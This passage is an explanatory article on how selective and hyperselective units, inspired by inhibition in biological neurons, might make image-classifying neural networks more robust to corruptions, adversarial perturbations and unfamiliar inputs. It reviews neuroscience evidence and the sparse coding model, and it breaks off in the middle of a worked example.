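# Selective response in neural networks as a route to robustness

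## What is a selective response, and why might it make a network robust?

An artificial neural network is a chain of layers, each made of simple units that turn many input numbers into one output number. In an image classifier, the first layer takes in pixel values, later layers take in the outputs of earlier ones, and the last layer gives a score for each possible class. Such a classifier can be very accurate on photographs like those in its training set but still fail on unexpected inputs. Snow or sensor noise may degrade the picture, someone may adjust the pixels to cause a mistake, or the picture may show none of the classes the network was trained on. One proposed remedy is to change the units so that each responds strongly to the pattern it has learned and weakly to everything else. The idea comes largely from neuroscience, since neurons in the visual system inhibit one another at nearly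 every stage.

### The weighted-sum unit and its weaknesses

The standard unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. This rule for combining inputs into one number is its integration function. The unit then passes the sum through a fixed nonlinearity, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. With w for the list of weights and x for the list of inputs, the response is ReLU(w·x). The nonlinearity is "pointwise", meaning that it depends only on this unit's sum and not on neighbouring units. Spratling and Schütt point out in *A more selective integration function to improve deep neural network models* (2025) that almost every multi-unit model since the perceptron of 1958, including convolutional networks and transformers, has used a weighted sum. Researchers have mostly varied the nonlinearity rather than the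 sum.

The sum conflates an input's strength with how well it matches the weights. A faint input that matches exactly can give the same sum as a bright one that matches badly.

A unit with weights (1, 0) gives a response of 1 to the input (1, 0), which matches the weights exactly. It gives the same response to the input (1, 5), which points 79 degrees away from the weights. Any change e at right angles to the weights w leaves the response unchanged, however large it is, because w·e = 0. A unit with 3,072 inputs has 3,071 independent directions in which the input can change without affecting the response, so its response is poor evidence that the pattern in its weights is present.

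Small input changes that align with the weights cause the opposite problem. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) considered an adversary who may change each input by at most ε. To shift the weighted sum the most, the adversary raises every input with a positive weight by ε and lowers every input with a negative weight by ε. If there are n inputs and the average weight has size m, the sum shifts by ε × m × n. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values. With weights of size 0.01 and a change of 8/255 per value (8 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale), the sum shifts by about 0.96. If the same changes have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the typical shift is only about 0.017.

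The growth with n depends on the individual weights staying the same size as inputs are added. If the weight vector keeps a fixed length, the aligned shift grows only with the square root of n, but the typical effect of random noise does not grow, so the gap between the two still widens. The 2024 textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* uses geometry to show something similar: for a linear classifier whose weights point in a random direction, the change needed to flip the answer is likely to be small compared with the input when the input has many dimensions.

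The effect is easy to produce. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a purely linear classifier to separate handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of them. After they shifted each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the worst direction for the classifier, it misclassified 99%. A deeper network trained on all ten digits got 89.4% wrong under the same treatment, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. They argue that deep networks, though nonlinear, behave almost linearly because people choose nonlinearities such as ReLU to make training easy.

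### Flat and curved response surfaces

The iso-response surface of a unit is the set of all inputs that produce the same response from it, and it gives a geometric way to describe how selective the unit is. Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, used these surfaces to compare ordinary units with units that inhibit one another.

Inputs to a unit can be drawn on a flat map, where distance to the right measures how much of the unit's preferred pattern is present and distance up or down measures some change at right angles to that pattern. For a weighted-sum unit, the lines of equal response are straight and vertical. A pointwise nonlinearity changes the response assigned to each line but cannot bend the lines. If each line instead curves to the right, away from the origin, both above and below the horizontal axis, then moving straight up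 or down from the axis crosses lines of lower response, so a change at right angles to the preferred pattern weakens the response.

Vilankar and Field (2017), in *Selectivity, hyperselectivity, and the tuning of V1 neurons*, named this property hyperselectivity. They contrast it with classic selectivity, which describes the stimulus that drives a neuron best. Hyperselectivity describes how fast the response falls as the input moves away from that stimulus, whatever the stimulus is.

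The simplest hyperselective unit takes the smaller of two filter outputs. Grüning and Barth (2021) built networks from such units in *Bio-inspired Min-Nets Improve the Performance and Robustness of Deep Networks*. If one filter has weights (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), the preferred direction lies halfway between them, and the input (1, 1) gives a response of 1. If the input moves at right angles to that direction, to (1.5, 0.5), the response halves to 0.5. A unit that averaged the two filters would still give 1. Grüning, Martinetz and Barth (2022) instead multiplied the two outputs in *FP-nets as novel deep networks inspired by vision*, which makes the response fall less, to 0.75. In both designs the unit works roughly like a logical AND, since both filters must be active for it to respond.

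Grüning and Barth use a fairly weak formal definition, under which a unit counts as hyperselective if at least one sideways change lowers its best response. Their filters cover 3 by 3 patches, so each unit has nine inputs, but its response depends on only two weighted sums. The input can therefore change in seven independent directions without affecting the response. A unit can be hyperselective in one plane and flat in the rest, so it matters how many directions an experimenter has measured.

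Ordinary networks can also build curved surfaces by stacking layers. For two non-negative inputs a and b, the smaller of the two equals a − ReLU(a − b), which two layers of standard units can compute. Paiton and colleagues accept this but note that the usual training objective doesn't ensure that it happens. Their proposal therefore concerns what a network learns easily rather than what it could represent.

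Curvature should make a unit harder to attack. To raise a unit's response as fast as possible, an attack moves at right angles to the iso-response surface. For a weighted-sum unit, that direction is always the weight vector, so the same change works from almost any starting image. If the unit is curved, the direction depends on the starting image, and the path bends towards the unit's preferred pattern. Paiton and colleagues infer that an attacker has to add something to the image that really resembles the pattern, which should take a larger and more visible change.

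This argument has a gap, because a unit can make the best attack harder to find without making it less effective. In an example from Grüning, Martinetz and Barth, a weighted-sum unit and a product unit both start at the input (0, 0.3), and an attack can change each coordinate by up to 1. The attack on the weighted-sum unit heads straight for the best point, while the attack on the product unit takes a long curved route, which they offer as a reason for greater robustness. But with enough small steps, the attack on the product unit still reaches the best point, (1, 1.3), where the response is 1.3, compared with 1 for the weighted-sum unit. A defence that only hinders the search may fail against an attacker who searches for longer, a problem related to gradient masking.

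Curved units also have a drawback. A flat unit ignores sideways changes completely, which is a kind of robustness when the pattern is present and the change is just clutter, whereas a curved unit loses some of its response. Goodfellow and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between precision and recall, in which linear units rarely miss their pattern but respond too strongly in unfamiliar situations, while units that respond only near one learned point raise few false alarms but generalise badly. Whether sharper units help overall depends on which kind of mistake was harming the network's performance more.

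### Three properties that share a name

Researchers use "selectivity" for at least three properties and often treat evidence about one as evidence about another. Here, "selectivity" means how sharply a unit's response falls as the input departs from the unit's preferred pattern. "Hyperselectivity" refers to the case where the input moves perpendicular to that pattern.

Class selectivity is about labels. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, take a unit's average response to each class and compute

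(highest class average − average over the other classes) ÷ (highest class average + average over the other classes).

A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0 for class selectivity, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. A unit whose average response is 0.9 to cats and 0.1 to everything else scores 0.8. A unit that responds only to one exact shape of corner could still score near 0, because corners appear in pictures of both cats and trucks. A high score does not require learning, as Lado (2025) notes that even untrained networks contain units that favour particular categories.

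Sparse activity is a third property, and it comes in two versions. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis*, a study of synthetic stimuli, sets out both. Lifetime sparseness describes one unit across many stimuli, and population sparseness describes many units during one stimulus. The same formula serves for both, with r standing for the n responses:

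S = (1 − (mean of r)² ÷ (mean of r²)) ÷ (1 − 1/n).

It gives 0 when all the responses are equal and 1 when only one of them is above zero.

These properties sometimes occur together, but not always. In the product networks of Grüning, Martinetz and Barth, the units with the most strongly curved surfaces also had sparser outputs. *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex* reports that, in the auditory cortex of awake rats, only a small fraction of neurons responded vigorously to any tone, even though individual neurons were broadly tuned. Half of the cells did not respond to the simple sounds in the experiment. The two versions of sparseness can also differ. *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* (2016) compared convolutional networks with an earlier dataset of 674 neurons from a high-level visual area. The neurons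 were sparser as a population than individually, while the reverse was true in every network layer.

Class selectivity can also rise without units falling silent. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), researchers trained networks with an added reward for class selectivity and counted the units that gave no response to at least half of the images. In one network, these units exceeded 10% of the total only at extreme reward strengths, well beyond the point where accuracy had dropped by more than 4%. So a finding that class selectivity helps or harms a network does not show whether curved response surfaces do.

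### Three tests of robustness

"Robustness" needs to be divided up in the same way. Most of the experiments use a handful of image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes), ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes) and its reduced version, Tiny ImageNet. "Clean accuracy" is accuracy on the ordinary test images.

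Corruption robustness is accuracy on images degraded by effects that were not chosen to cause errors. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard datasets. One of them, ImageNet-C, applies 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts at five levels of severity. There are smaller versions for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and networks are not supposed to train on any of these images. Some papers report plain accuracy, averaged over corruptions and severities. Others report mean corruption error (mCE). For each corruption, they add up the network's error rates over the five severities and divide by the same total for AlexNet, an older network used as the baseline. The mCE is the average of the 15 ratios, expressed as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower values are better. ResNet-50,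 a widely used deeper network, scores 76.7.

A network can have a low mCE simply because it is more accurate overall. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also compute a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error to measure how much corruption increases its error. By this measure, they found that robustness had, if anything, decreased from AlexNet to the ResNets, although clean accuracy had improved greatly.

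Adversarial robustness is accuracy when each image has been altered, within a size limit, in the way most likely to cause an error. Experimenters can't check every alteration, so they run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. The fast gradient sign method takes one step, changing every pixel by the maximum allowed amount in whichever direction increases the network's error. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and stays within the limit. The measured accuracy is an upper bound on robustness, because a better attack might find errors that this one missed. Some papers instead measure how large a change the attack needed, or how many predictions it changed.

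Out-of-distribution rejection tests whether a network can recognise that an input belongs to none of its training classes. The experimenter shows the network familiar and unfamiliar images and records a confidence score for each, often just the highest class probability. The usual summary is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. An AUROC of 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. The AUROC does not measure whether the network labelled the familiar images correctly.

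A network that does well on one of these tests may do badly on the others. In the example with 3,072 inputs, a worst-case change had about 55 times the effect of random noise of the same size per pixel, so a network can withstand noise and still have no protection against an adversary. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on images with random noise of the same size as their attack. The error rate under attack was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another, compared with 89.4% without noise.

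A network can also reject noise well but still misclassify adversarial images. The same researchers tested a network of radial basis function units, which respond only near a learned point. It never mistook pure random noise for a digit, whereas a standard deep network did so 98% of the time. Under the adversarial attack, it still got 55.4% of the digits wrong, although with very low confidence. When Spratling and Schütt replaced the weighted sum with a measure of how consistently the inputs match the weights, AUROC on SVHN rose from 85.7% to 98.0%, but accuracy on corrupted images fell from 51.4% to 46.0%. Leavitt and Morcos found that lowering class selectivity made networks more robust to corruptions but less robust to adversarial attacks.

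### A hypothesis that can fail

The claim to test is that weakening units' responses to inputs that do not fit them should reduce errors on a specified test when clean accuracy and network size are held equal. For rejection, an error means treating an unfamiliar input as familiar. Without these controls, a network that made fewer errors only because it was larger or a better classifier overall could seem to support the claim.

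Published comparisons meet these conditions to different degrees. Paiton and colleagues matched the number of trainable weights, kept accuracy similar, and matched how well each network's confidence reflected its error rate. Grüning, Martinetz and Barth counted changed predictions instead of errors, so that a network would not look robust merely because it started out more accurate. Spratling and Schütt matched parameter counts to within about 1%, but their networks beat conventional ones only after they also replaced the pooling and the training loss. Their gains may come from the more selective units, the other two changes, or some combination.

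The hypothesis fails a given test if the gain in robustness vanishes under a stronger attack, or if ordinary units do just as well with the same loss, pooling and training. A fairly direct check on the unit that takes the smaller of two filter outputs would be to average the two outputs instead. Both networks would have the same number of weights, but only the one that takes the smaller output would have curved response surfaces in that layer.

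## What do biological neurons do with inputs that do not fit?

The argument from neuroscience has four premises: neurons detect particular patterns; inhibition weakens their response to inputs that do not fit; this inhibition curves their iso-response surfaces; and the resulting selectivity helps explain why animals see reliably where artificial networks fail. The later premises have less evidence than the earlier ones.

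### Neurons as pattern detectors

In *Summation and inhibition in the frog's retina*, Barlow (1953) recorded from ganglion cells, the neurons that carry the retina's output to the brain. Each cell has a receptive field, the patch of retina where light can excite it. Barlow measured how bright a spot in that patch had to be to make the cell fire, and found that light just outside the patch could make the cell harder to excite. A fly within striking distance would roughly fill the receptive field of one type of cell, and Barlow suggested that these cells act as fly detectors. A passing shadow covers the surroundings as well as the patch, so inhibition cancels much of its effect.

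Later work extended this picture to the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. Many V1 cells prefer edges or bars at one orientation, but some are more selective. In *Complex Pattern Selectivity in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2018) showed thousands of images to awake monkeys and found that a large percentage of cells in the upper layers of V1 were highly selective for complex patterns.

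Cortical cells seem to vary in selectivity, and not all are as selective as they could be. In *Origin and Function of Tuning Diversity in Macaque Visual Cortex*, Goris, Simoncelli and Movshon found that V1 cells differ in how precisely they are tuned to orientation because both their receptive fields and their nonlinear sharpening differ. They concluded that this mixture encodes natural images more efficiently. Sharpening every unit in an artificial network equally would therefore depart from the biology.

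### What the different kinds of inhibition do

In the retina, interneurons pool signals from a neighbourhood of cells and send inhibition back to them. In *Retinal Lateral Inhibition Provides the Biological Basis of Long-Range Spatial Induction*, Yeonan-Kim and Bertalmío (2016) describe the classical model of this as a "difference of Gaussians", a narrow hump of excitation minus a wider hump of inhibition. The model is a weighted sum, with positive weights in the centre and negative ones around it, so its iso-response surfaces are flat and an ordinary convolutional filter can learn it. Artificial networks also have inhibition, in the form of negative weights. According to Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2024), in *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, these make up half of the learned weights in a typical deep network. They argue, from experiments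 that removed inhibitory connections, that negative weights help to make units selective.

Cross-orientation inhibition is harder to get from a weighted sum. If a V1 cell fires strongly to vertical stripes and not at all to horizontal ones, its response to the vertical stripes falls when an experimenter lays horizontal stripes over them. In a weighted-sum unit, the horizontal stripes would leave the sum unchanged.

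The standard explanation is divisive normalisation, in which the pooled activity of a group of cells divides each cell's response. Sawada and Petrov (2017), in *The divisive normalization model of V1 neurons*, credit this model, together with linear filtering and rectification, with accounting for a wide range of recordings from single V1 cells. A simple version is

response = d² ÷ (σ² + sum of d² over the pool),

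where d is a cell's rectified filter output and σ is a constant that controls when the response levels off. Suppose σ is 1 and vertical stripes give the cell a d of 3, with the rest of the pool silent. The response is 9/10, or 0.90. Horizontal stripes that give another cell in the pool a d of 3 cut it to 9/19, or 0.47. Doubling the strength of the vertical stripes on their own only raises the response from 0.90 to 0.97. So the response depends more on what else is in the image than on how strong the image is. It falls even when the preferred pattern is present in full, however, because the pool does not distinguish a bad match from harmless clutter.

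Surround suppression can work against the hypothesis. Stimuli outside a V1 cell's receptive field often reduce its response, and the reduction tends to be large when they resemble the stimulus inside. *Primary Visual Cortex as a Saliency Map* describes this effect for orientation and colour. In a field of identical bars with one tilted bar, the cells that prefer the common orientation suppress one another, and the tilted bar evokes the strongest response among the orientation-tuned cells. A cell can therefore respond weakly to a bar that perfectly matches its preferred orientation because the surrounding bars share that orientation.

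Push-pull inhibition depends on the polarity of the input. Some V1 cells have zones where light excites the cell and zones where dark does. The opposite polarity in the same zone inhibits the cell. The excitation is called the push and the inhibition the pull. If they are equally strong, the cell behaves like a weighted sum of its inputs, because the pull supplies the negative values that excitation alone can't carry. If the pull is twice as strong as the push, inputs of 1 and 1 to two zones still give a response of 2, but inputs of 3 and −1 give only 3 − 2 = 1, even though their ordinary sum is also 2. Fluctuations that make some inputs negative therefore lower the response more than equal positive fluctuations raise it, which is why engineers have tried push-pull layers as noise filters.

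Neurons can also be selective without inhibition. *A common directional tuning mechanism of Drosophila motion-sensing neurons* describes two classic models of cells that respond to motion in one direction. Both compare signals from neighbouring points after delaying one of them. In the Barlow-Levick detector, delayed inhibition suppresses motion in the wrong direction. In the Hassenstein-Reichardt detector, the delayed signal instead amplifies motion in the right direction. Because both mechanisms produce a preference for one direction, whether a circuit suppresses mismatches or boosts matches cannot be inferred from that preference alone.

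### Which cells have curved response surfaces?

Vilankar and Field's paper on hyperselectivity in V1 compares models and reports no new recordings. It shows that sparse coding and some models of gain control produce curved surfaces. It also shows that this curvature would mislead physiologists, because mapping a hyperselective cell's receptive field with spots or gratings gives a systematically wrong estimate of its best stimulus. These are good reasons to look for curvature in real neurons, but they aren't evidence of how common it is.

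Firing rates alone can mislead about how a neuron combines its inputs, because they have a threshold and a ceiling that can make a purely additive cell look strongly nonlinear. Gollisch and Herz (2012), in *The iso-response method*, review a way to avoid this problem by holding the response constant and adjusting the stimulus. A computer counts the spikes after each presentation, alters the stimulus and tries again until the cell fires a chosen number of spikes. It repeats this search for different mixtures of two stimulus components, and the stimuli it finds form a curve. Since they all produce the same output, the threshold and ceiling cannot affect the curve's shape. A straight line means that the cell adds its inputs, and a circle means that it adds their squares.

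In *Closed-Loop Measurements of Iso-Response Stimuli Reveal Dynamic Nonlinear Stimulus Integration*, Bölinger and Gollisch (2012) used this method on ganglion cells in isolated salamander retinas. They studied cells that respond to dimming, split the centre of each receptive field into two halves and varied the contrast in each half. Of 45 cells, 20 (44%) had the hyperselective shape. These 20 cells needed relatively little contrast when both halves dimmed together and much more when only one did. The researchers called them homogeneity detectors because they seem suited to detecting large, uniform objects, even faint ones.

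Most of the other 25 cells had curves that bent the opposite way. Many of these curves were roughly circular, as if the cell squared the dimming in each half and added the results. If both halves dim by 1, the total is 2. A sideways move to 1.5 and 0.5 raises the total to 2.5, whereas the same move halved the response of the unit that takes the smaller of two filter outputs. A curved surface can therefore make a cell either more or less tolerant of departures from a pattern, so finding "nonlinear integration" does not by itself support the hypothesis.

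Inhibition did cause the hyperselective shape in this case. When the researchers blocked all inhibitory transmission with drugs, all four homogeneity detectors they remeasured lost that shape. They summarised each curve with a number that is below 1 for hyperselective curves and above 1 for curves that bend the other way, and its range across the cells rose from 0.44–0.79 to 1.05–1.60. Blocking inhibition also made the cells more sensitive, so they reached the target response at lower contrast, but shrinking the stimulus to bring the contrast back up did not restore the original shape. The data also didn't fit another explanation the researchers considered, that the synapses from the excitatory cells were tiring under strong local stimulation.

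This could give only limited protection. The inhibition arrives slightly late, and when the researchers matched stimuli by the time of the first spike instead of the number of spikes, even homogeneity detectors had ordinary rounded curves. The shape also depended on spatial scale. When the two stimulus components were interleaved in a fine checkerboard, with squares of 60 to 75 micrometres on the retina, the cells added them almost linearly and the hyperselective shape disappeared. A disturbance at that scale that brightened some squares and darkened others equally would average out, as it does in a flat unit, and leave the response about the same. The 44% figure is also uncertain as an estimate for the whole retina, since the team selected cells with large, clear spikes.

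For V1, the clearest measurements concern colour. Horwitz and Hass (2012), in *Nonlinear analysis of macaque V1 color tuning reveals cardinal directions*, recorded from single cells in awake monkeys and searched for mixtures of signals from the retina's three types of colour receptor that gave the same response. For about half of the cells, these mixtures formed a flat surface, as they would for a weighted sum. The rest had curved surfaces, but not all of them were hyperselective. Gollisch and Herz describe one cell with an open, saddle-like surface (a hyperboloid), which was especially sensitive to one colour combination and never reached the target response for some others. Another had a closed, egg-shaped surface (an ellipsoid), like the cells that add squares. Fewer than half of the cells must therefore be hyperselective, at least for colour. Gollisch and Herz hypothesize that inhibition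 produces the hyperboloids, as it does in the retina.

Brain scans are less useful here than recordings from single cells. *A quadratic model captures the human V1 response* fitted ellipses to three people's V1 responses to coloured patterns. The model allowed only elliptical contours, and each measurement pooled many cells, so hyperselective cells could have been present without being detected.

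All of these experiments vary only two or three components of the stimulus, but an image has thousands, and nobody has measured a V1 cell's response surface in nearly that many directions. The recordings indicate that some cells are hyperselective in some planes, while many others add their inputs or have response surfaces that curve the other way.

### Inhibition need not be selective itself

Gittelman, Wang and colleagues (2012) showed in *Inhibition shapes response selectivity in the inferior colliculus by gain modulation* that inhibition can sharpen a cell's preferences without being stronger for the stimuli the cell rejects. They used recordings from awake bats to build models of cells in the inferior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that processes sound. Many of these cells prefer one sound over another, such as a falling sweep over a rising one. The researchers measured this preference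 as the difference between the two spike counts divided by their sum, which gives 1 when only the preferred sound evokes spikes and 0 when both evoke the same number.

A threshold is enough to produce the effect. Suppose the preferred sound delivers 10 units of excitation and the other sound 8, and the cell fires one spike for every unit above 5. It fires 5 spikes for the preferred sound and 3 for the other, giving an index of 0.25. If inhibition subtracts the same 3 units from both, the cell fires 2 spikes for the preferred sound and none for the other, and the index rises to 1.

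The models created a preference in five ways. In two, only the excitation differed between the sounds. In two others, only the inhibition differed, and in the last, the delay between excitation and inhibition differed. Removing inhibition took the index from 1 to 0 every time, so an experimenter who blocked inhibition and counted spikes could not have distinguished the five. Gittelman and colleagues then gave the models synaptic inputs derived from five real cells. In most cases, inhibition strengthened the preference mainly by lowering firing rates and changing the gain (the number of spikes per unit of input).

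This matters for network design because standard units already have uniform inhibition followed by a threshold. Subtracting a constant b from the weighted sum gives ReLU(w·x − b), where b is the ordinary bias term. This silences weak matches but, like any pointwise nonlinearity applied to a weighted sum, leaves the iso-response surfaces flat. The inhibition behind the salamander result, by contrast, must have varied with the stimulus, because a constant subtraction acts after the cell has combined its inputs and so can't change the shape of an iso-response curve.

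Inhibitory cells vary in how selective they are. *Optotagging in primate cortex uncovers excitatory and inhibitory neuron specializations* describes two example cells from V4, a later visual area. The excitatory cell preferred particular bars and shapes. The inhibitory cell preferred near-vertical bars but had no preference for a particular group of shapes.

Inhibition can also shut out a whole source of input, whatever pattern it carries. Some inhibitory neurons connect to dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Separates Relevant and Irrelevant Information* reports a 2016 model of this by Yang, Murray and Wang. In the model, inputs from different pathways, such as vision and hearing, cluster on different branches. Inhibition normally suppresses these branches, and the circuit opens a pathway by suppressing the inhibitory cells that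 act on its branches. This works even when the inhibitory cells connect densely and at random, and the clustering can develop through learning. The brain's current task or context decides which pathway opens, so both loud and faint noises would be shut out while someone reads. This mechanism, which is so far a proposal from a model, differs from a unit responding weakly to a pattern it doesn't recognise.

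### Doesn't the cortex suppress what it expects?

Predictive coding seems to imply the opposite of the hypothesis. In this theory, higher brain areas predict the activity of lower ones, which send up mainly the prediction errors. Expected stimuli should therefore evoke weaker responses than unexpected ones. There is good evidence for this basic effect. In one fMRI experiment, volunteers saw pairs of objects in which the first predicted the second. Responses throughout the object-processing pathway, including V1, were weaker when the second object was the predicted one.

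Researchers disagree about which neurons expectation suppresses. In the dampening account, also called cancellation, it suppresses neurons tuned to the expected stimulus, because their signals are redundant. In the sharpening account, it suppresses neurons tuned to other stimuli, leaving a cleaner representation of the expected one.

Sharpening and dampening both predict a drop in total activity. Suppose that the neurons preferring a stimulus fire at 10 and the others at 4, for a total of 14. Sharpening might reduce the others to 1, for a total of 11. Dampening might reduce the preferring neurons to 6, for a total of 10. The share of activity from the preferring neurons would rise from 71% to 91% with sharpening but fall to 60% with dampening. An experimenter therefore has to look at the pattern of activity as well as its size to tell the accounts apart.

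In the object-pair experiment, researchers found dampening in object-selective cortex but not in V1. Other results favour sharpening. Kok and colleagues, in work excerpted by MindBlog (2017), found that a neural pattern resembling the expected stimulus appears shortly before the stimulus does. *Center-surround inhibition in expectation* used sounds to predict the orientation of a visual pattern. Sharpening should create a zone of inhibition around the expected orientation, while cancellation should produce a steady gradient. The study reported the inhibitory zone, but a reviewer pointed out that attention or working memory might have contributed, since each sound was always paired with the same orientation. The study also lists single-cell, electrical and brain-imaging experiments that favour sharpening, so neither account depends on a single method.

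The contradiction with selectivity is mostly a matter of vocabulary. In this research, an "unexpected" stimulus is one that is improbable given what came before, which is different from one that doesn't match a neuron's preferred pattern. "Surprising" would be a clearer word. Suppose a tone usually precedes a horizontal bar, and one neuron prefers vertical bars. A vertical bar after the tone would be surprising but match the neuron perfectly, while a horizontal bar would be predictable but match it badly. A brain could therefore boost its response to surprising stimuli while each neuron still responded only to its own kind of pattern.

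Some models of prediction error use neurons that have preferred stimuli of their own. The error-computing circuit in *Circuit-level modeling of prediction error computation of multi-dimensional features in voluntary actions*, for example, contains 280 excitatory and 40 inhibitory neurons of this kind. A classifier that looks at one photograph at a time has no preceding events to make an image surprising, so experiments on surprise are weak evidence about what its units should do. Sharpening resembles the hypothesis in that it silences neurons tuned to other things, but it depends on a prediction, which such a classifier doesn't have.

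### Does selectivity explain why biological vision is robust?

The last premise holds only if biological neurons resist small, harmful changes better than artificial units do, and if selectivity is the reason. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested this resistance directly by running adversarial attacks on a monkey's brain. They recorded from 21 sites in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the main pathway for recognising objects, and each site picked up activity from several neurons.

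Designing an attack requires knowing which pixel changes will move the response, and nobody has a complete description of the monkey's visual system. The researchers therefore fitted an artificial network to the recordings, attacked the network and showed the altered images to the monkey. They retrained the network on the new responses and repeated the cycle over six days. The effect of the smallest alterations on the real neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the last. To compare neurons with artificial units, the researchers divided each change in response by the recording site's normal variation across images.

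The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in a standard ResNet-50. But units in two adversarially trained networks, which had learned from attacked images, were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites. The attacks on the networks used complete knowledge of them, while the attacks on the brain relied on an imperfect model of it, so the brain's true sensitivity can only be higher than measured.

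The attacks could also overturn a site's preferences. The researchers measured the size of an alteration as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, so turning one pixel from black to white counts as 1.73. Alterations of about 4, on average, made an image from a site's least preferred category evoke as much firing as its favourite category. At 10, the altered images drove the sites to 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the favourite category. These images usually did not look like members of that category. This seems to conflict with the inference by Paiton and colleagues that an attacker of selective neurons has to add something resembling the preferred pattern, although a favourite category is only a rough guide to that pattern.

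Despite this result, monkeys may still be harder to fool than networks. Guo and colleagues attacked one site at a time, but an animal's decision draws on many neurons, and a single alteration may not be able to push them all in the same harmful direction. Still, the adversarially trained networks at least matched the measured robustness of IT using ordinary weighted-sum units, so the brain's inhibition, whatever it contributes, isn't needed to make individual units this stable.

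The brain has other features that could make it robust without selective units. One is noise, since real neurons respond differently each time the same image is shown. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) reports that adding similar randomness to artificial networks made them less vulnerable to adversarial attacks, for sounds as well as images. The noise made the representations of clean and attacked inputs overlap, but it also somewhat reduced performance on clean inputs.

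Researchers can also train a network to match brain activity without first deciding which feature of the brain matters. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages in neurally guided deep convolutional neural networks*, studied networks trained both to classify images and to match human brain scans, with one set of networks for each of seven visual areas. These networks resisted projected gradient descent attacks better than ordinary ones, and matching later visual areas gave larger gains than matching V1. Matching random signals, or brain responses to the wrong images, did not bring the same benefit.

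The researchers tested whether the networks had become more robust because they used a different level of detail. The more robust networks relied more on the medium-sized detail that people use to recognise objects, with a correlation of 0.98 between this reliance and robustness. But when the team trained new networks to favour medium-sized detail, those networks were less robust than the baseline. Favouring coarse detail made networks modestly more robust, and favouring both again made them less robust than the baseline. Reliance on medium-sized detail was therefore not the cause, despite the near-perfect correlation, and the argument from inhibition to robustness has so far rested on a much weaker link than that correlation.

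Shao and colleagues suggest that robustness comes instead from how the whole population of units arranges images, with each category in a compact group that is easy to separate from the others. They cite earlier work in which copying only the coarse arrangement of human brain responses qualitatively reproduced the benefit. Selective neurons might help create this arrangement, but the guided networks acquired it through a change in their training target, without added inhibitory circuits.

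## How does competition between neurons make each one more selective?

The sparse coding model explains why neurons would inhibit one another. Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed it in 1996, and neuroscientists have since used it as a theory of V1. A layer of neurons reconstructs the image it receives by adding together a few stored patterns, each scaled by one neuron's response. If two neurons store similar patterns, one of them can often reconstruct most of what the two would together, so the neuron whose pattern fits the image better should suppress the other. When researchers train such a layer on photographs, the patterns come to resemble edges at particular orientations, much like those that many V1 cells prefer.

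### The energy and the circuit that lowers it

Let s be the image, written as a list of pixel values. Neuron k has a pattern Φₖ, scaled to length 1, and a response aₖ. The reconstruction ŝ is the sum of all the patterns, each multiplied by its neuron's response. For a given image, sparse coding looks for the responses that minimise an energy:

E = ½ × (squared length of s − ŝ) + λ × (sum of the responses).

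The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second adds a penalty of λ for every unit of response, so a neuron should stay inactive unless its response lowers the first term by at least as much as it raises the second. A larger λ gives fewer active neurons and a less accurate reconstruction.

An ordinary layer computes its responses in one pass, but here the best response of each neuron depends on the others. The locally competitive algorithm (LCA), which Christopher Rozell and colleagues introduced in 2008, is a network that finds the responses by repeated adjustment. Each neuron has an internal state u, comparable to the voltage across a real neuron's membrane. In the version that Paiton and colleagues used, where responses can't be negative, the network repeats four steps:

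1. Each neuron computes the weighted sum bₖ = Φₖ·s. This is its feedforward drive.
2. It subtracts inhibition from every other active neuron n, equal to that neuron's response times the overlap of the two patterns, Φₖ·Φₙ.
3. Its state u moves a little way towards the result.
4. Its response becomes u − λ if u is above the threshold λ, and 0 otherwise.

The rule for inhibition follows from the energy. If neuron k is active, a small increase in its response stops lowering E when Φₖ·(s − ŝ) = λ. Writing out ŝ turns this condition into aₖ = bₖ − (overlap × response, summed over the other neurons) − λ, which is where the four steps settle. Neurons whose patterns are at right angles represent different parts of the image and don't inhibit each other. Earlier convergence results for this kind of network don't cover the LCA, because its threshold is abrupt, but Balavoine, Romberg and Rozell (2011)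 showed in *Convergence and Rate Analysis of Neural Networks for Sparse Approximation* that it still has good convergence properties.

The neurons learn their patterns without labels. Once the responses have settled, each active neuron shifts its pattern slightly towards s − ŝ, the part of the image that the layer did not reconstruct.

In the locally competitive algorithm (LCA), how much one neuron suppresses another depends on how similar their patterns are. Other layers make neurons compete by dividing their responses by a shared total or by keeping only the k largest.

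### Two neurons competing for one input

Suppose two neurons have patterns (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the threshold is 0.1. Both patterns have length 1, and their overlap is 0.6.

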